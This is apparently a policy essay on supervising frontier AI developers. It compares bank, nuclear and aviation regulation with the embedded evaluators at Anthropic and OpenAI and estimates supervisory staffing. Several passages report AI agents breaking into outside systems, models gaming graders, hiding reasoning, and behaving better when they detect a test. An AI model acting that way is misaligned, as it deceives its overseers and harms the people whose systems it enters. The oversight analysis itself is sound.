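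## Whether the precedents carry over to frontier AI

Supervision is expensive and its safeguards are imperfect, so a government needs a strong reason to extend it to another industry. Wills thinks frontier AI provides one. His argument in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* has three premises:

1. No other form of regulation can reduce the risks of frontier AI without giving up too much of its benefit.
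2. Reducing those risks matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion.
3. Supervisors could succeed in reducing them.

Wills concludes from these that governments should supervise companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have the law ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly gather information and spread good safety practices among developers. They would delay or stop a model only if they later found a serious risk. This gradual start matters to his case because he concedes that many of the worst risks are still speculative.

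Banking and nuclear power share five features that help explain why governments supervise them so closely. Firms can gain from gaming fixed tests, outsiders cannot understand the firms from standard reports alone, and conditions can worsen between scheduled inspections. A failure can do enough damage to justify the expense of close supervision, and there are few enough large firms for each to have its own team of supervisors. Frontier AI seems to have all five features. The comparison is only suggestive, because both regimes also grew out of political reactions to disasters.

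### Regulating the developer

Wills's example of a legal trigger, the computing power used in training, can miss capable models. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That month OpenAI released o1, which, once trained, performs better when it uses more computing power on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

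Even how to count the operations is open to dispute. Suppose a training run uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and generating artificial data for it took another 2 × 10²⁵. The law covers the model if both count toward the total, which is then 1.1 × 10²⁶, but not if only the training run counts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any developer that spends more than a set amount, such as $1 billion a year, on AI research and development. Legislators can follow company budgets more easily than technical changes in models. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse still, because developers would have a reason not to look for them.

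They also argue that an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker, because a failure inside the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Staff could let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging a safety system, and no test of a single model would reveal either mistake. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart if one is a skilled agent and the other has hazardous knowledge that the agent lacks.

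This supports Wills only in part, because Ball and Ramakrishnan argue about whom the law should cover and leave open how strict its requirements should be. A government could regulate developers through fixed rules without giving officials much discretion. A spending threshold also misses a developer that copies expensive methods cheaply. Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had both reproduced o1's approach by mid-2025, and an American supervisor would have little authority over DeepSeek however much it spent.

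### Why a test of the finished model comes too late

Officials have more need to look inside an AI company if a test before release can't catch the important dangers. The 2026 intrusions at OpenAI and Hugging Face are strong evidence against relying on such a test. They happened during OpenAI's internal training and testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught them, because the problem arose much earlier.

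According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. If each case was confined to one run, an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. A supervisor would therefore have to ask the developer to search its own records, then judge whether the search was adequate.

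Warning signs can also disappear before release. For example, the written reasoning of an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) might include a plan to satisfy the grading software without doing the task. If the developer then trains the model on examples of better reasoning, such plans may stop appearing. A test of the final version might not reveal whether the tendency is gone or the model has only stopped writing it down.

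Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) warns that after enough corrections of this kind, a developer may in effect be training the model to show no warning signs. The mortgage-selling bank improved its stress-test score in much the same way. Apollo proposes that outsiders examine checkpoints, training data and the developer's record of its corrections. They could do this during training, so it need not delay a release. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether problems are easier to detect during training, and it has an interest in the answer because it intends to do such assessments itself.

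Outside testers have also had little time. The blogger miclchen records in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the British government's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. It had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. Longer tests would help, but they would still miss whatever happened before they began. The institute has suggested testing at intervals throughout a system's life, for example when a model exceeds the previous best performance or gains new tools.

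All this is good evidence that someone independent should look inside developers before release, but it does not prove that the job requires government officials with discretion. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place within the companies, but that outside evaluators have begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A law could require every developer to give such access. A government could also license private regulators and let each developer choose one, but developers would then be tempted to pick the most lenient. American banks have a similar choice, because they can change supervisors by changing their charters.

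The voluntary arrangements are too new to have proved inadequate, but their limits are already visible. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that OpenAI's first agreements give evaluators less access than its chief executive promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't affect the company's decisions. Testing only the finished model is clearly not enough, but private inspection from inside the companies has barely begun, so Wills's first premise is plausible but unproven.

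### How much is at stake

The risks are less speculative since the 2026 incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems without their developers intending it. But the known damage is far smaller than that of a banking crisis or the 737 MAX crashes, so Wills's second premise still depends on predictions about more capable models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give a reason for concern that depends less on such predictions. If hundreds of millions of people, businesses and public agencies use the same AI system, one attack on it could disrupt many of them at once, even if the model itself could not do anything catastrophic. Large banks pose a similar danger because so many others depend on them.

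The small number of firms also makes supervision more practical. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten American frontier developers, few enough for a regulator to study each one closely. That could change if dangerous systems become cheaper to build.

### No accepted measure of risk

Wills's third premise, that supervisors could succeed, is the hardest to defend, because there is no accepted way to quantify how serious a problem with an AI model is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, can estimate how much a broken pump raises the chance of core damage, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can express its concern about a bank's bonds as an amount of capital.

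NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that AI companies and outside evaluators agree that the science is far from able to ensure that systems behave as intended. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to learn much from a test about behaviour outside the test setting. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the AI Security Institute found that many tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions.

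This objection is serious against a law that bans any model scoring above a fixed limit, but weaker against supervision. The earlier regimes had accepted measures and still made their worst mistakes. Davis-Besse's green grades and Silicon Valley Bank's healthy capital ratios gave no warning.

Supervisors can also assess evidence without reducing it to one number. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support:

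- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never tried to during internal use.
- The developer would detect any reasoning about subversion.

A supervisor could check the claim about internal use by asking which uses the company monitored and who read the alerts. If some of the company's most powerful agents had been left unmonitored, the supervisor could conclude that the company could not support the claim, without having to estimate a probability.

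The lack of a measure would still make a supervisor's job harder. Officials use the NRC's colours to decide when to respond, and a capital requirement sets how much capital a bank must hold. An AI supervisor who asked for "better monitoring" could not say when to respond or how much monitoring is enough, and the developer might reasonably call the demand arbitrary. Supervisors might then concentrate on policies and committees, which are easier to check, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

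### A short history and rapid change

The nuclear industry had decades of experience with boric acid, though the inspectors at Davis-Besse made little use of it. Frontier AI has only a few years of history and a handful of well-documented accidents. This short record makes it difficult to calculate the chance of a rare disaster. It also weakens supervisors' judgment, because they learn from past cases which odd details matter.

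*Frontier AI Regulation* warned in 2023 that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that, for now, the main purpose of regulation may be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Officials' inexperience is therefore a good reason to give them a right to information, but a weaker reason to let them order changes. A supervisor who cannot yet tell which training practices are dangerous may forbid the wrong ones. Wills's gradual start would reduce that risk, provided no serious accident happens while officials are learning.

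Developers can also change a training method or give a model new tools within weeks, so a fixed test or a one-time approval quickly becomes obsolete. Supervisors who receive information continuously can adapt, but some of their expertise also becomes outdated. If a supervisor of AI developers needed as long to learn the job as an NRC inspector needs to learn a plant, much of what they learned about a model would be out of date by the time they finished.

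Knowledge of the company would stay useful longer than knowledge of its models. A supervisor could learn who has the authority to halt a training run, and whether managers listen to safety staff when a deadline is close. Supervisors would still have to decide faster than they often do in banking. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors took a year to turn from the bank's liquidity to its interest-rate risk, and an AI developer might have replaced its best model more than once in that time.

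### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better when it detects a test, so test results can understate the danger, whereas a bank's bonds lose the same amount of value whether or not an examiner is watching.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. But o3 is an old model, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models misbehave.

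Test awareness also seems to be growing. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported rates of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models. Models don't always put this awareness in writing. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found unwritten signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones, so a supervisor who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of the signs.

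Test awareness does more harm to fixed test scores than to supervision, because supervisors can look for other evidence. NRC inspectors visit at night and don't announce which activities they will watch. An AI supervisor could study records of a model's ordinary work inside the company, which looks less like a test. Apollo also wants outside evaluators to have the same tools as the developer's own testers and to see a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.

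This would help only if somebody could interpret the evidence. If a model also learned to recognise when the company was monitoring its ordinary work, those records could be misleading too. Nobody has invented a method for detecting this, and giving supervisors legal discretion would not provide one.

### Objections to giving officials discretion

Wills accepts that supervisors could use their power arbitrarily. The best answer is that company executives already have this discretion. Without a supervisor, they decide whether a risky model is safe enough to use, and the public has no say. The law can also require officials to give written reasons and let companies appeal, as British banks can.

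An appeal is less useful in a fast-moving market, because a developer that wins after a year cannot recover the sales it lost. Political abuse may also be more tempting than in banking. Models answer questions about elections and public figures, so an official who can delay a release could press a developer to change those answers without putting the request in writing. Fixed terms may not protect an official who refuses to apply such pressure, as the dismissal of an NRC commissioner in 2025 suggests.

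Regulation can also protect established companies by imposing costs that newcomers cannot afford. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that a high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and reserve the government's limited expertise for the largest developers. But the problem would return when a growing company reached the threshold. Supervisors would have based their idea of good practice on its larger rivals, and might distrust an unfamiliar but safe method. American banks make a similar complaint about their supervisors.

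Mission creep is another danger. Officials with wide access to AI companies would be an obvious choice to handle privacy, discrimination or job losses too, which could leave them less time for the gravest risks. Wills would confine them to the most serious risks and leave the rest to other regulators. That is sensible, but legislatures can add duties later, as Parliament did when it gave the PRA a growth objective ten years after the PRA opened. The boundary may also be unclear from the start. Fraud, for example, is normally a police matter, but it would be a serious risk of this kind if an AI system committed it on a scale that threatened the banks.

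The most practical objection is that giving more people access to a developer's secrets creates more opportunities for theft. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The visiting evaluators in that review used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

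A developer can protect material that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much anyone can copy. In its proposal for training assessments, Apollo Research acknowledges that ideas are harder to protect, because a valuable design may fit in a few sentences and nobody can make an evaluator forget it. Apollo would rely on confidentiality agreements, and notes that financial auditors and chip factories already handle rival companies' secrets.

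Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical safeguards for remote evaluations. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that evaluators need secrecy too. A developer that saw the evaluators' test questions in advance could train a model to pass.

A confidentiality agreement may deter an evaluator who wants a job at a rival developer, but it will not stop a foreign intelligence service. A government supervisor would also know the secrets of several developers, especially after a horizontal review, so one compromised official could expose more than an employee of any single company could.

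Testing by outsiders can also cause accidents. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity tests, including a test that was supposed to be isolated. Supervisors could reduce this risk by watching the developer's tests instead of running their own, but they would then depend more on what the developer chose to test.

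## What the evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see, publish and stop

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with access to its internal systems and staff. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit such evaluators. A bank examiner has a statutory right of entry, but an embedded evaluator needs the developer's consent, which gives the developer a large say in the terms.

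Both chief executives had promised evaluators generous terms. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down and bring evaluators into its laboratories. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reports that he said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

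Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic describes the relevant commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised, because a company could arguably keep it by hiring an auditor to check selected records.

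### Negotiations over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters' sources were anonymous, but The Indian Express adds that Reuters had seen an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

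The companies also discussed ways to prevent leaks. Their employees might watch the evaluators at work, and evaluators might have to agree not to work at two developers at the same time. But staff are less likely to speak freely in front of a company observer, and a ban on working at two developers would make horizontal reviews harder.

### The terms at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can see far more than an outsider who receives a finished model a few days before its release.

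Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege, and details of the models' architecture.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

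News accounts differ on what those categories are. CNA reports that customer data, privileged material and model architecture are off limits to METR, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as examples of what Anthropic may redact. If Anthropic can redact only these three, it has given up most of its control over METR's evidence. But Anthropic also describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. If it can redact that too, METR could lose much of the evidence for its conclusions about risk.

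METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Under these terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute.

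Anthropic had already named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. Faculty's work is to include testing models and assessing whether they behave as intended. In October Anthropic said the partnership was still at an early stage and that Faculty had more limited access and publication rights than METR.

Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair with respect to access. METR's team works in the company's offices, can learn how the company normally operates, and can ask questions without first suspecting wrongdoing. But unlike a bank examiner, METR cannot write findings that the company has to act on.

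METR has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner, whose letters to a bank are normally confidential. It also needs that freedom more, because a bank supervisor can use secret evidence to justify an order, while METR has to persuade people, and redactions make its reports less persuasive.

### What METR found in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what an evaluator can achieve inside Anthropic. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for more dangerous models.

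METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and that it held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

Their main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

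METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

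The central figure may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on harder work, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

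Access to the company still made a difference, because someone who tested only the released models would have missed the most recent evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

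METR also used its judgment to discount some evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the employees had answered with little thought and because a whole company speeds up less than one person's tasks do. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were less sceptical of what the bank's managers told them.

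### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

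The harm to readers from redaction is clearest on the question of whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers lack what they would need to form their own view.

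Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

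Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the opposite case in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that it is too early to treat evaluators as auditors who check a company against a standard, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers can develop such standards only if they can see and criticise the evidence themselves instead of relying on somebody's private judgment.

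Both arguments have force. A method that makes AI research much faster would help careless rivals as well as careful ones, and Anthropic could not take it back after publishing it. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction. METR's staff disagreed about some of the evidence, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts might have resolved some of that uncertainty if they had seen the evidence.

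### Why the November report does not test the October terms

On 15 October, Anthropic promised narrow redactions. It made sweeping ones in a report published three weeks later, but this did not break the promise because, as McCandlish explained, the report's project was separate from the embedded evaluator programme and began well before it.

The redaction rights also differed. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The terms announced on 15 October limit redactions to categories defined in advance and explicitly allow METR to say whether it thinks each one was justified.

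The November report is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic uses a broad right to redact, but it cannot show how the company will use the narrower one. A better test will come when METR uses its employee-like access to publish something Anthropic would prefer to keep private. The narrower terms may make little difference if Anthropic can still remove information because it might help a competitor.

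### The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report

On the same day, METR published a shorter companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had read both the public and private versions of the August risk report, so it could compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company believed.

The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. It added that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

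Like Boeing's description of MCAS, the public wording made the issue look less pressing than it was, without being plainly false. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This is a strong argument for giving outsiders internal documents, because nobody could have noticed the difference by testing a model.

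METR had also found fault with Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from elsewhere and judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public version, so an evaluator can sometimes get a document corrected without the power to require it.

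### The four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The company offers them model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, but each assessor receives only what its assessment needs. At Anthropic, METR starts with general access, with certain exceptions.

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. The assessment will use the four claims described earlier, about training, testing, internal use and detection. Apollo will publish one report on what training rewarded and another on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect a problem. Each report will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

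OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to The Geek's Russian news report *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

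A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company switched off a monitoring tool for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the tool's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but a true statement may stay unpublished if no record supports it.

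METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. One will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from scored tasks. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and can examine checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. The other would test the monitoring, but METR and OpenAI had reached only preliminary agreement on it.

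Interpretability researchers from Goodfire, who study a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour, will be placed at OpenAI. They will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

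Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment late in training, looking for gaps and improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bank supervisors do something similar when they check a bank's risk models instead of building their own. The review can expose weak tests, but it won't necessarily show whether OpenAI's managers act on bad results.

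### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics say these terms fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

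Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that there is a procedure for confirming what they learn informally.

That procedure may work well when Apollo knows whom it wants to interview, but it is much less useful to a worried employee who wants to keep the conversation from managers. Many of Boeing's unit members knew how to report undue pressure but feared the consequences. An OpenAI engineer with similar fears would hardly feel safer if Apollo had to tell the company first.

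OpenAI also points out that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations, and says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the access is deep and covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Source code, training records and unreleased checkpoints are more than most earlier evaluators received. A pilot with limited access can be a sensible way to learn how to protect secrets.

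In its announcement, OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they satisfy the Accord, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. So OpenAI appears to have kept the weaker promise it made at the White House, but not yet the stronger one Altman had made earlier that month.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

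Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and some have other reasons to please them. Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and Tom's Guide reports that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture appears not to meet.

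When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it acknowledged that money from a common pool or from government would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. Until a common fund exists, an evaluator needs another source of money, and a large consultancy can supply staff that a small nonprofit could not.

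METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR, although developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to bill for model use. The access and tokens have some value, but METR does not depend on Anthropic for salaries the way Boeing's unit members depend on Boeing.

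Even so, METR needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep its access. Anthropic could decline to renew an evaluator's access after an unwelcome report, whereas a British bank that pays for a section 166 report does not decide whether there will be another. METR's criticism of the February and August risk reports is evidence that it has not softened its conclusions to protect its access. Faculty has no comparable public record at Anthropic yet.

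### What an evaluator can stop

The announced terms don't let an evaluator halt a training run, delay a release or order the company to fix a fault. After METR's November report, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against that policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic still decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

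Evaluators can influence a company indirectly by informing people with more power over it. METR's findings were clearly relevant to investors, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Governments can also sue. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators' reports could help in such cases, but lawsuits over past incidents are a slow way to prevent new ones.

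A unit member at Boeing was less independent than METR's staff but had more formal power, because they could hold up certification by refusing to approve a report. The table compares the two companies' arrangements with the older regimes. Entries in the OpenAI column apply to all four assessors unless they name one.

| | PRA team | Resident inspector | ODA unit member | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
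|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The PRA | The NRC | The manufacturer, with FAA approval since the 2020 Act | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four |
| Who pays | The PRA, from fees on the firms it oversees | The NRC, largely from fees on plant owners | The manufacturer | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free tokens | METR's donors, for METR's work |
| What they can see | Whatever information the PRA requires from the bank | The plant and its records, at any time | The company's data on the work they assess | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | What OpenAI agrees each assessment needs; no internal Slack |
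| What they can publish | Little, since findings are confidential; the PRA normally publishes formal requirements | Quarterly inspection reports | Nothing as part of the role | Its own assessments, with redactions in set categories | Apollo: two reports, with redactions and limits on using what staff say |
| Who can order a halt | The PRA | The NRC, but not the inspector alone | The FAA; a unit member can only refuse approval | Only Anthropic, under these terms | Only OpenAI, under these terms |
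| Who can end the arrangement | Parliament, but not the bank | Congress or the NRC, but not the plant's owner | The FAA, for any reason | Anthropic or METR, since it is voluntary | OpenAI or the assessor, since it is voluntary; Apollo's pilot lasts four months |

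## How many people a supervisor of frontier AI would need

METR has six people inside Anthropic. A government supervisor would need far more, because it would have to cover every developer, stay for years and defend its orders if a company appealed. Staffing at bank, nuclear and aviation regulators gives some idea of how many, but these agencies count staff so differently that no single ratio can be applied to AI.

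### Staffing in the older regimes

For 2026/27 the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) has budgeted £347 million and 1,385 full-time posts to regulate 1,254 firms, or about 1.1 posts per firm. This average is a poor guide to how many people it assigns to a large bank, because 352 of the firms are credit unions and some of the staff write policy or process applications. The cost per post is more useful, at about £250,000 a year including pay, technology and central services.

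OCC staffing better indicates how many supervisors a large firm requires. In 2019, GAO counted about 720 OCC examiners for the 20 largest national banking groups, an average of 36 per group. The total number of supervisors is higher, because the Federal Reserve supervises the groups' parent companies with its own staff.

The NRC can assign as few as two resident inspectors to a plant because specialists in its regional offices do the deeper inspections. Anyone who counted only the inspectors on site would have missed the long vacancy in the regional office that oversaw Davis-Besse.

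In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimated from a 2021 FAA document that about 226 officials nationwide oversaw aircraft manufacturers and everyone to whom the FAA had delegated work. The figure is rough because they divided one FAA division's staff equally among six tasks. At Boeing alone, more than 520 unit members answered the company's 2016 survey. Even if all 226 officials had worked only on Boeing, each would have had more than two unit members to watch on average.

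| Regime | Ratio | Year and source | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA | 1.1 posts per firm | 2026/27, Prudential Regulation Authority | How many people work on each large bank |
| OCC | 36 examiners per large banking group | 2019, GAO | Federal Reserve supervisors of the same groups |
| NRC | At least 2 resident inspectors per plant | Undated, NRC | Regional and headquarters specialists |
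| FAA | Fewer than 1 official per 2 Boeing unit members | 2021 and 2016, Stein and colleagues and Boeing's survey | How many of the officials worked on Boeing |

### The public bodies that test AI now

In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind. According to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May. The total is probably higher, because the institute also lists policy, operations and strategy teams.

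Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026. In October the government promised another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period the money covers. It would raise the annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, but by less than 20% if spread over ten.

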